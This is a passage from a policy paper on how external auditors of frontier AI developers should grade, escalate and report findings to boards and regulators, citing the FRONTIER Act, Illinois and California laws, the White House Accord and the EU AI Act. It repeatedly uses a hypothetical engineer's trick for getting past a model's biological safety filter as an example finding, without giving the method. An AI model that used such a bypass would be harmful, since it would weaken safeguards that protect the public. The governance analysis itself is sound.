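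The food formula avoids these problems, but almost any weak safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe, so copying it would put too many findings in the top grade. A better test is whether someone could take a specific route to catastrophe now, with no working safeguard in the way. The engineer's trick meets this test once it is public, if the model is still available. Until it is public, it belongs in grade 3, unless the auditor has reason to think outsiders have found it themselves. When a finding fits two grades, the auditor should choose the higher. MDSAP's guidelines apply the same principle to a failure that breaches several requirements.

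### How much evidence the auditor needs

Auditors usually start with an odd log entry or an employee's complaint rather than a clear fault, so which findings they report depends heavily on how sure they must be before they have to act.

The lowest thresholds usually require the auditor only to investigate. In the U.S. Code, the threshold "has or may have occurred" triggers only a financial auditor's duty to inquire. Similarly, under *21 C.F.R. § 1.654*, a food certifier with "reason to believe" that a facility may no longer comply must do whatever monitoring is necessary to find out.

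Australia requires auditors to report to the regulator on fairly modest evidence. Company auditors must notify the regulator, ASIC, when they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" a significant breach of company law. ASIC interprets this as an honest suspicion with a just cause. A single unsupported allegation would probably not be enough, but the auditor does not need to finish an investigation or have admissible evidence. The auditor should record the grounds in its working papers, which makes the suspicion harder to forget later.

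The FRONTIER Act sets different reporting thresholds for developers and IVOs. A developer must report a critical safety incident once it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and Levi and colleagues report the same standard in the Illinois law. The test is whether the facts would support the belief, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by declining to draw the obvious inference. An IVO must send an extra report or refer an imminent catastrophic risk only when it "determines" that the conditions for doing so exist. The independent assessor may therefore wait for more certainty than the company it assesses.

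That wording lets an IVO postpone its duty indefinitely without doing anything plainly improper. Suppose it finds the engineer's note on 1 June. It asks for the full test logs, which arrive two weeks later, and then hires a specialist to repeat the attack. The specialist succeeds in July, but the developer disputes the method. In August a senior partner asks for another round of tests. Each step is normal professional caution, but the IVO still hasn't determined anything, so the deadline for its report hasn't started to run. Financial auditors face the same temptation under Section 10A.

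False alarms are a good reason not to require a report on every suspicion, because they waste officials' time and can damage a blameless company. Developers may also share less with an auditor who reports rumours. A committee considered this problem in a proposal to make directors and officers report suspected misconduct to the company's auditor (Parliament of Australia, 1999). It asked whether "mere suspicion" should be enough, or whether the person must believe that misconduct was at least reasonably likely.

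Whether a finding should leave the audit team should depend on the harm that a false alarm or a missed danger would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm about a catastrophic risk costs $10 million in delays and staff time, that a real catastrophe costs $1 billion, and that a timely report would prevent it half the time. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 2 per cent. If the false alarm cost $100 million, the threshold would be about 17 per cent. Even that is well below the confidence most auditors would need to call a finding a determination. Late reporting of a missed routine test would do much less harm, so the auditor can take longer to establish the facts.

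Reasonable suspicion should therefore be enough for a report of an imminent catastrophic risk, as long as the auditor states how uncertain the finding is. For grades 2 to 4, reasonable suspicion should be enough to tell the board committee, and reasonable belief should trigger the report to the regulator. Existing rules partly follow this pattern. MDSAP auditors must give notice when they "perceive" a public health threat but when they "detect" fraud, so reporting a threat requires less proof than reporting fraud. Food certifiers must have discovered an actual condition, but they need only think it could cause serious harm.

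### Refused access and pressure on the auditor

A developer can also prevent a finding by withholding evidence from the auditor. If it refuses to hand over the filter's test logs, the auditor cannot confirm the engineer's note and may have nothing to report under any of the five grades. A developer with damaging records would then be better off withholding them than cooperating. Refused access, restricted scope and pressure on the auditor should therefore be reportable in themselves.

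Australian law already treats interference this way. Under section 311 of AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001), an auditor must notify ASIC of any attempt to unduly influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead a person involved in an audit, or otherwise interfere with its proper conduct. The attempt does not have to succeed or, unlike a suspected breach of company law, be significant. ASIC expects a notice even if someone has since fixed the problem. Auditors of pension funds have a similar duty under AustLII's *Superannuation Industry (Supervision) Act 1993* (1993).

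The FRONTIER Act has a weaker rule. An IVO would have to describe any material limit on its scope or access in its regular assessment report, but a refusal would not require an extra report between assessments. The IVO could refer a refusal to the Attorney General as a violation, but would not have to. The compliance auditor would be required to disclose even less. Its report would have to describe the information it reviewed, leaving readers to work out what was missing.

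The argument against a separate trigger is that refusals are often innocent. Developers have good reasons to guard model weights and details of dangerous capabilities, and auditors sometimes ask for more than they need. If auditors had to report every delayed document to the regulator, officials would spend their time on petty disputes, and developers would route every conversation with the auditor through lawyers. An auditor could also threaten to report a developer to win arguments that have little to do with safety.

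The FRONTIER Act allows developers to make a compliance auditor read documents on the premises or to limit note-taking. The auditor need not report such restrictions if they can still see the evidence. When the developer does withhold evidence, the auditor should first ask the board committee to overrule the refusal, unless the delay could be dangerous. If the developer still withholds the evidence, the auditor should judge how serious the refusal is by what it prevents them from establishing. Withholding an old training schedule might be a minor lapse. If the developer withholds the only records that could show whether the filter works, the auditor should report that to the regulator as they would an inadequate safeguard.

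If an executive offers next year's contract in return for a softer conclusion, or threatens to cut off access to the next model, the auditor should tell both the board committee and the regulator right away, even if the finding at stake is minor. A developer may still dispute a draft finding as forcefully as it likes, provided it argues from evidence.

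## Reports to management and to the board

An auditor normally reports a finding to managers first, because they can correct errors in the finding and start fixing the fault. This works badly when the finding is about those same managers. Escalation therefore needs fixed stages, and the auditor needs to know when to skip one.

### The route from the audit team to the board

In the earlier example, an executive releases a model although its filter blocked only 940 of 1,000 dangerous requests, ten short of what the framework requires. The auditor should first copy the test records, in case someone alters them, and then ask the team that ran the test whether they are complete. The team may have repeated the test the next day and the filter may have passed. The auditor should show the team its evidence but not its draft conclusion, because knowing the test well does not give the team special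 authority on how serious the failure was.

If the auditor confirms the facts, it sends a written notice to a senior officer named in the engagement contract. Naming the recipient prevents a later argument about whether anyone told the company. At Anthropic, the natural choice would be the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's policy, this officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). An auditor who found an assessment inadequate would therefore be notifying one of the two people who had accepted it.

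The auditor next reports to an independent committee of the board. The officer's reply should go with the report, but the officer should not be able to delay it. The full board needs the report if the remedy requires a new framework or a delay too expensive for the committee to approve alone.

An auditor should bypass anyone who made or approved the decision in question, or who knew about it and concealed it. It can often do this without skipping a level of management, by writing to another senior officer who had no part in the matter. If the chief executive approved the decision, the auditor should go directly to the committee, because the other officers answer to the chief executive. If a committee member is implicated, the report should go to the other members, and if the whole committee is implicated, it should go to the directors who are not on the committee.

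Sometimes every director has been involved in the decision under audit. Sharma reports that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must both approve the risk report when the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its systems add little to the risk from other companies' AI. An auditor who found that argument unsound would be criticising the whole board. The directors should still get the auditor's report, because they might change their minds, but somebody outside the company needs it too.

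The auditor doesn't have to prove misconduct before bypassing an executive, but it should write down its reasons. The executive may have an innocent explanation, so the committee should hear from them before reaching any conclusion about their conduct.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to create the last part of this route. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The document runs to two pages including the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It commits each company to four layers of controls:

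1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
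4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The fourth layer gives the committee the right to read the reports and makes it responsible for remedying the problems they identify. A committee that does not act on a serious finding breaks the commitment. The third layer is looser because an evaluator can satisfy it. Evaluators often test models without judging the company, so a committee might receive accurate test results and still not learn that an executive had ignored them.

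The signatories did not agree on how quickly an auditor must report or how long a company may take to fix a fault. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that they also set no penalties, chose no federal agency to supervise them and created no government certification. The accord does not require the auditor to report anything to a regulator. The news agency IANS reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn it into law.

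The companies do not have to use the same auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard, so a director at one company may be unable to tell whether its results are worse than a competitor's. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

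The first dates came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place;
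- by 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

These deadlines are for setting up the system, not for handling findings. Their order also matters, because a company could let its executives choose the auditor in December, introduce the auditor to the committee in January, and still meet both deadlines.

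The White House announced these steps for the six companies as a group and, according to CNA, did not name any auditor they had hired. Anthropic and OpenAI had board safety committees before they signed. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would have to create a committee for this work or give it to an existing one. Anthropic also plans to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

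### What makes a board committee useful to an auditor

The American rules for audit committees already contain most of what a safety committee needs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit committee hires and pays the financial auditor and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. It must have a procedure for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

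The power to appoint and dismiss is the most important of these because it changes whom the auditor has to please. A safety auditor whose contract depends on the head of research has a reason to be lenient with the research department. If the committee decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor risks more by hiding a finding from the committee than by annoying an executive. Management can still influence the choice by recommending candidates or complaining about costs. Crowell & Moring note that California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors, which could give committees candidates from outside management's list.

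Dismissal needs the same protection as appointment, because an executive who can end the contract halfway through an audit can undo the committee's choice of auditor. The contract should require the committee's vote for any early termination, and the departing auditor should be able to tell the committee what was still unresolved.

The PCAOB, which regulates financial auditors, lists in its standard AS 1301 what an auditor must tell a company's audit committee. The list includes disagreements with management, even those later resolved, and significant difficulties during the audit, such as long delays, unavailable staff and unreasonable restrictions. The auditor must tell the full committee about these matters before it issues its audit report, though it can tell the chair first if a matter is urgent.

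An AI auditor could adopt this list with few changes. Disagreements with management are especially informative in AI because there are few agreed standards. Suppose the auditor wanted to call the release of the model with the failed filter a material deviation, but settled for "an area for improvement" after three meetings with management. The final report would make the release look like a minor problem, but under a rule like AS 1301 the auditor would also have to tell the committee what it first thought and why it changed its mind.

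The auditor should send its report directly to the committee, because even honest managers tend to soften bad news when they summarise it. Management can attach a response but should not edit the text. If the factual check led to changes, the committee should receive a list of them. Some details, such as a working method for getting past a biological filter, may be too dangerous to circulate even among directors. The auditor can give those to one director with the right expertise and tell the others what it has left out.

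Private sessions give the auditor a chance to raise doubts it hasn't yet put in writing. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet periodically with the external auditor, the internal auditors and management, each separately. A safety committee should hold a private session with the auditor at every regular meeting. If it holds one only when the auditor asks, the request will alert executives that something is wrong.

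The committee also has to decide what will happen next and record it in the minutes, for example: "The head of safeguards will repair and retest the filter by 30 June, and the auditor will check the result." A minute such as "the committee noted the report" does not show what will happen next. If the committee accepts the risk instead of ordering a repair, the minutes should give its reasons and the names of those who agreed. Sharma similarly recommends that when executives override a safety pause, the company should record who decided and why before the release, so that the chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later".

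The audit-committee rules cover only financial auditors, so a listed developer could comply fully and still let management hire and dismiss the organisation that examines its models.

### The boards that would receive the reports

The five developers differ in how much independence their committees could have. The most important difference is who can replace the directors.

| Developer | Likely recipient of an audit report | Who chooses the directors |
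|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee of the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote on the other three |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation appoints the company's board |
| Google DeepMind | Audit and Compliance Committee of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of the votes |
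| Meta | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | A committee of SpaceX's board | Elon Musk, who held most of the votes before SpaceX went public in June 2026 |

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so its financial auditor, but not its safety auditor, now has a duty under Section 10A to report illegal acts to the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

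According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, but if one of them has a conflict of interest or a long illness, the other must judge a finding alone.

The full board is less independent. Anthropic lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, among its seven directors. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee. An auditor with a finding about either of the Amodeis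 should therefore ask to meet the other five directors without them.

OpenAI's committee has more formal power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in September 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee belongs to the foundation, which controls the company, so the company's managers cannot abolish it. But many of the same people have served on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so a director who approved a release at the company may later have to judge it at the foundation.

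At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the reports would probably go to the audit committee, which at companies of this size spends much of its time on accounts, tax, privacy and lawsuits. Its members often come from finance, so they know how to question an auditor but may not be able to tell whether a safeguard is weak. A separate safety committee would have more time and could recruit directors with technical knowledge, but it would lack the audit committee's experience of dismissing auditors and disagreeing with finance directors. The companies could bring in that experience by putting one or two audit committee members on the new safety committee.

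### When a founder controls the votes or the developer is a subsidiary

Controlling shareholders choose the directors but do not run the committee's meetings. Until they replace its members, a committee with the right charter can question executives, commission a second test and refuse an approval that the company's rules require. Zuckerberg could not cancel an audit report just by voting his shares. But committee members may never refuse an approval if they expect to lose their seats for doing so even once.

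Anthropic's trust partly solves this because the trust, not the founders, can remove most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees joined them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that holders of the publicly traded shares cannot outvote either the founders or the trust.

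They would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms in court. Sharma explains that an investor or group could sue only after holding at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a full year, and would have to keep that stake throughout the case. The offer price values the company at about $1.1 trillion, so such a stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Investors who don't meet these requirements keep their other legal remedies, and the voting trustees and the founders' company can enforce the terms separately.

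OpenAI's board showed in November 2023 that formal authority may not be enough to make a decision last. The directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors objected and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute shows that directors need to explain themselves to employees and investors quickly, and a clear report from an outside auditor would help them do that. It doesn't show how staff would react to documented evidence of a dangerous release, because it did not begin with an audit report.

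Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to take such a report seriously. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. A safety committee that meets regularly makes that failure less likely. Once the auditor has delivered a warning, the directors cannot easily claim ignorance. But the law mostly punishes directors who made no effort to oversee the company or consciously ignored warnings, so an honest decision to accept a risk would probably not make them liable.

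A director who loses the argument can also resign over it. If a listed company's executives know that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement to the SEC within four business days. The company must also publish any letter the director writes about the disagreement. A director at Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX could use this rule to make public a dispute that the controlling shareholder would prefer to keep private.

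An auditor of a subsidiary first has to find the board that can stop a release. Google DeepMind builds models, but other parts of Google put them into search engines, phones and cloud services. If an auditor reported only to DeepMind's leaders, they might accept the findings and still be unable to withdraw a product. The engagement contract should therefore name a committee of the parent company as the recipient and let the auditor follow a finding into other divisions. The same applies to xAI, where SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and satellites.

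Sharma's advice about money applies to all five developers. He suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills and promises to customers. A committee that learns the cost only after the auditor's warning may find that the company can no longer afford to stop.

### Internal audit as a second route

External auditors spend limited time at a company, but an internal audit team is there all year and can raise findings with the board between their visits. Jonas Schuett argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that the most ambitious AI developers should have such a team. It would continually assess how the company manages risk, stay organisationally independent of senior managers and report directly to the board. Schuett expected the team to give directors a more accurate picture of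 the risks and employees somewhere to take their concerns.

He acknowledged that a team of this kind costs money and slows work down, that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits, and that it depends on people who are able and willing to find faults.

This route worked at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Her boss, the finance chief Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan within weeks. The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud. Cooper could bypass Sullivan because she already had direct access to the committee and knew its chair.

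An internal audit team could follow up on an external auditor's findings in much the same way. It would keep a list of unresolved findings, check each fix and tell the committee about missed deadlines. The international standards for internal auditors also cover cases where a manager decides not to fix a fault. If the head of internal audit thinks the company is accepting too much risk, they must discuss it with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve the matter, tell the board.

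The internal team in the accord's second layer may not be independent enough for this. It has to check the controls and make sure problems get fixed, so it could end up judging its own repairs. Safety engineers should repair the filter, and internal auditors who had no part in the repair should test it. The accord lets each company decide whom the team answers to. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Anthropic and Meta list their shares, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it.

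External auditors should still report directly to the committee rather than rely on the internal team to pass their reports on. Managers can cut the internal team's budget or block a team member's promotion, and the external auditor may need to report that the internal team missed something.

### Should a finding stop at the board?

Some arguments favor sending findings only to the board. The directors can order a repair, delay a release or dismiss an executive at once, while a regulator might need weeks to understand the problem. WorldCom's directors, for example, acted once they had the evidence. Staff may also speak more freely to an auditor if they don't expect officials to read their words. Finally, a developer is more likely to grant deep access if it controls where the results go, and without that access an auditor finds little to report.

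*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, published by a US Senate subcommittee in 2002, found that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had told the company's audit committee in 1999 that some of its accounting practices pushed the limits of what was acceptable. Andersen softened the warning by saying that it was comfortable with the accounting. The committee's members were experienced and could have asked for a second opinion, but they let the practices continue. Reporting to the board failed because the auditor was hesitant and the directors were incurious, and no regulator heard the warning.

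Directors also answer mainly to the company and its shareholders, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are neither. A board might judge in good faith that a large profit is worth a small chance of disaster, and better information would not change its mind. The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance profit against the interests of people the company's conduct affects, but the directors decide how. The accord's signatories claimed that their four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but if reports go no further than the board, the public has only the company's word that the directors read them and acted.

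A finding should go only to the board if someone outside the company can later check what the directors did about it, and not otherwise. A later check is not enough for an inadequate safeguard, a false statement or an imminent catastrophic risk. The regulator should hear of these even if the directors respond well, because the people in danger are not represented on the board.

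## Reports to the regulator

A regulator can learn of an auditor's finding in four ways. The developer can forward the auditor's report, or the auditor can send it to the developer and the regulator at the same time. The auditor can also alert officials to a grave danger without waiting for the next report, and the regulator can appoint its own examiner. Forwarding gives the developer the most control over what officials read, and it is the only method an American state has enacted for audits of frontier AI.

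### Illinois: the developer forwards the report

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as the Illinois State Association of Counties reported in *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, to use the law's formal title, requires the auditor's report to contain:

- a conclusion on whether the developer has substantially complied;
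- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior people responsible for the framework enough power;
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the methods of the audit and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
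- the lead auditor's signature.

The audit covers the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different part, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether the state gets the report automatically or has to ask for it. Levi and colleagues read the law as requiring automatic delivery, and the enacted text supports them. Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted version to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The next clause also lets both offices request the report, which may explain the disagreement. It adds little,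 because the developer may redact the requested copy in the same way.

The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Suppose the auditor reports that an executive released a model whose biological filter had failed the promised test. The developer could reasonably redact how the filter works. If it also redacted the score, officials would learn that there had been a material deviation but not how badly the filter had failed.

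The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the original text for five years. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a document doesn't comply with the law, but would first have to show that a redaction was unnecessary without knowing what the developer removed. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests, apparently because it expected that the state might sometimes obtain them, but it did not require anyone to hand them over.

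The developer's safety staff can take serious concerns directly to the state, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that they may use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. The law creates no such channel for the auditor. As in California, an auditor could report a critical safety incident as a member of the public, but could not report a failed test or a weak safeguard through that route.

### California: oversight of the auditors themselves

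California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an auditor to tell the state what it has found at a developer.

The first law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. It calls them independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act does. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A designated auditor must report each year to the agency and the legislature, but the report need not name any developer. It must cover the auditor's standards and methods, changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application.

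The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. People can complain to the agency about an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency may therefore receive complaints about auditors but no reports from them.

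AB 1405 prohibits registered auditors from preventing or punishing certain whistleblowing by their employees. An employee whose firm has concealed a finding may be able to report it to officials, but only if that employee has the courage to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act: one report through the developer, another filed directly

Reports from the FRONTIER Act's two kinds of review would reach a new US Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by different routes.

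| | Annual compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least once every six months |
| Who sends the report to the Under Secretary | The developer, after receiving it from the auditor | The IVO, at the same time as it sends it to the developer |
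| Reports between regular ones | None | Supplemental reports when earlier conclusions no longer hold |
| Referrals to officials | No provision | Optional for violations, compulsory for imminent catastrophic risk |

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model but improves on it in one respect, because the Under Secretary should receive the full audit report. The drafting obscures this, since one clause has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted copy and another gives officials access on request to a redacted version. But the general rule on redactions requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, and the developer must publish the audit report. The Attorney General and the state attorneys general who sign up for copies would still get only the redacted version. The U.S. House of Representatives could remove the doubt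 by deleting the reference to redaction from the clause on access.

An IVO's report reaches the Under Secretary unredacted, and the developer cannot delay it. The developer may omit sensitive material only from the version it later publishes. If an official thinks the developer omitted too much, the Under Secretary can compare that version with the original and decide whether it did. Illinois has no equivalent procedure.

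Even with simultaneous filing, a developer could influence the report before the IVO files it, because the bill doesn't prohibit the IVO from sharing a draft with the developer. But the IVO must certify that the final report omits no material information. It must also keep the supporting materials for at least five years and give officials access to them on request. If those materials include the drafts, an official could check whether the IVO softened a finding.

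The bill also names "the very large frontier developer", rather than its board, as the recipient. An IVO could therefore satisfy the law by sending its report to an executive whose decision it criticises, and the Under Secretary might read about the problem before any independent director does. Commerce could fix this in its regulations. Until it does, the IVO's contract would have to.

### Supplemental reports and referrals

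An IVO would have to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer if it determined that any of the following was true:

- its earlier finding that the developer's mitigation was acceptable is no longer valid;
- the corrective actions it recommended earlier would no longer be enough;
- something the developer told Commerce in response to an earlier assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

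The report must explain what changed, recommend any further corrective action and assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk.

All of these triggers depend on an earlier report. If an IVO discovers a dangerous weakness two months into its first engagement, it has no earlier finding to withdraw, so it has no duty to send a supplemental report. An IVO that has already called a safeguard inadequate does not have to report that the safeguard has become worse, unless its recommended remedy would now fail too. In both cases the IVO can issue an ordinary assessment report early, because the bill sets only a minimum frequency. A better trigger would cover any serious new deficiency, whether or not the IVO had reported on the subject before.

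The IVO may also refer violations to the US Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general. This power covers only violations of the section on independent verification, such as refusing access or misleading Commerce about a repair. Breaking the framework or hiding a critical safety incident would violate a different section, so the IVO would have to describe the violation in an assessment report and rely on Commerce to pass it on.

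Imminent catastrophic risk is the only matter an IVO must refer. It must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that the risk exists, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The compliance auditor has no such duty. A developer with $3 billion in revenue over 36 months needs a compliance audit but not an IVO, so its auditor could discover an imminent danger and comply with the bill by reporting any deviation only to the developer. The danger to the public does not depend on the company's revenue, so the duty to refer should cover both kinds of auditor.

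### What an emergency order could do

The Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A narrow order could require the developer to withdraw only one feature or one group of users' access. Orders would apply by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid them by making small changes.

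The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Courts can hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issues a final order.

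A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. If the developer applies on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on the fortieth day. The Secretary then has five days to make a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses. Under the bill, the Secretary cannot then make a final order, which requires a provisional order in force, or a second provisional order on materially the same facts. A department short of specialists could therefore lose its power over a dangerous model by missing the deadline.

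Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations. A person who wilfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

A referral does not oblige the Secretary to act or reply. The Secretary must tell Congress about any order within three days, but the bill does not mention reporting a decision not to issue one. Under the bill, these orders are the only way the federal government, including the President, can restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an IVO whose referral went unanswered would have no other federal official to ask for a halt.

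The bill may change before anyone has to use these powers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with him, is revising it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and if Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters must reintroduce it.

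The July version would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, which would probably end the Illinois audits before or soon after they begin. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

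### When the regulator appoints the examiner

European Union law lets the regulator start an examination itself. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must include the panel's reasons and the relevant facts. An auditor cannot issue an alert, but it could try to persuade the panel to issue one, as far as its confidentiality terms allow.

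Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after such an alert, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts work for the Commission, so the developer does not select them or receive their findings first. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request that the developer add safeguards, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act scheduled these powers to begin on 2 August 2026.

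An Article 92 evaluation examines the model, so it may not reveal a flawed decision by management. To learn that an executive had overruled the safety team, the Commission would need to use its separate power to demand documents.

For routine evaluations, the EU relies on developers to forward the results. Its general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to use qualified independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. They send the AI Office a report on each model and include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations permit. An evaluator that finds something alarming therefore relies on the developer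 to report it, unless the evaluator's contract provides otherwise.

British financial regulators have much more experience of appointing examiners. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a financial firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm, or they can appoint the skilled person themselves. The regulator decides what the skilled person must examine. The financial firm pays either way, and if it makes the appointment, the regulator must approve its choice. The contract must allow the skilled person to pass important information directly to the regulator. An AI regulator could copy this system so that the developer pays the examiner but the regulator controls the work.

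The review of the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling business customers shows that a regulator may be unable to act on an examiner's findings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced in January 2014 that the consultancy Promontory would carry out the review. Promontory delivered its report in September 2016 and found widespread inappropriate treatment. In July 2018, more than four years after the announcement, the FCA concluded that it had no power to discipline the bank for that treatment, because most commercial lending was outside its rules.

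A skilled-person review suits disputed questions that can wait, such as whether a developer's board really controls its releases. It would be far too slow for a dangerous model that the public can already use. The FRONTIER Act contains a partial version of such a review. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check a repair or after a critical safety incident, but the developer would normally still have chosen the IVO.

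### Bank auditors' duty to report

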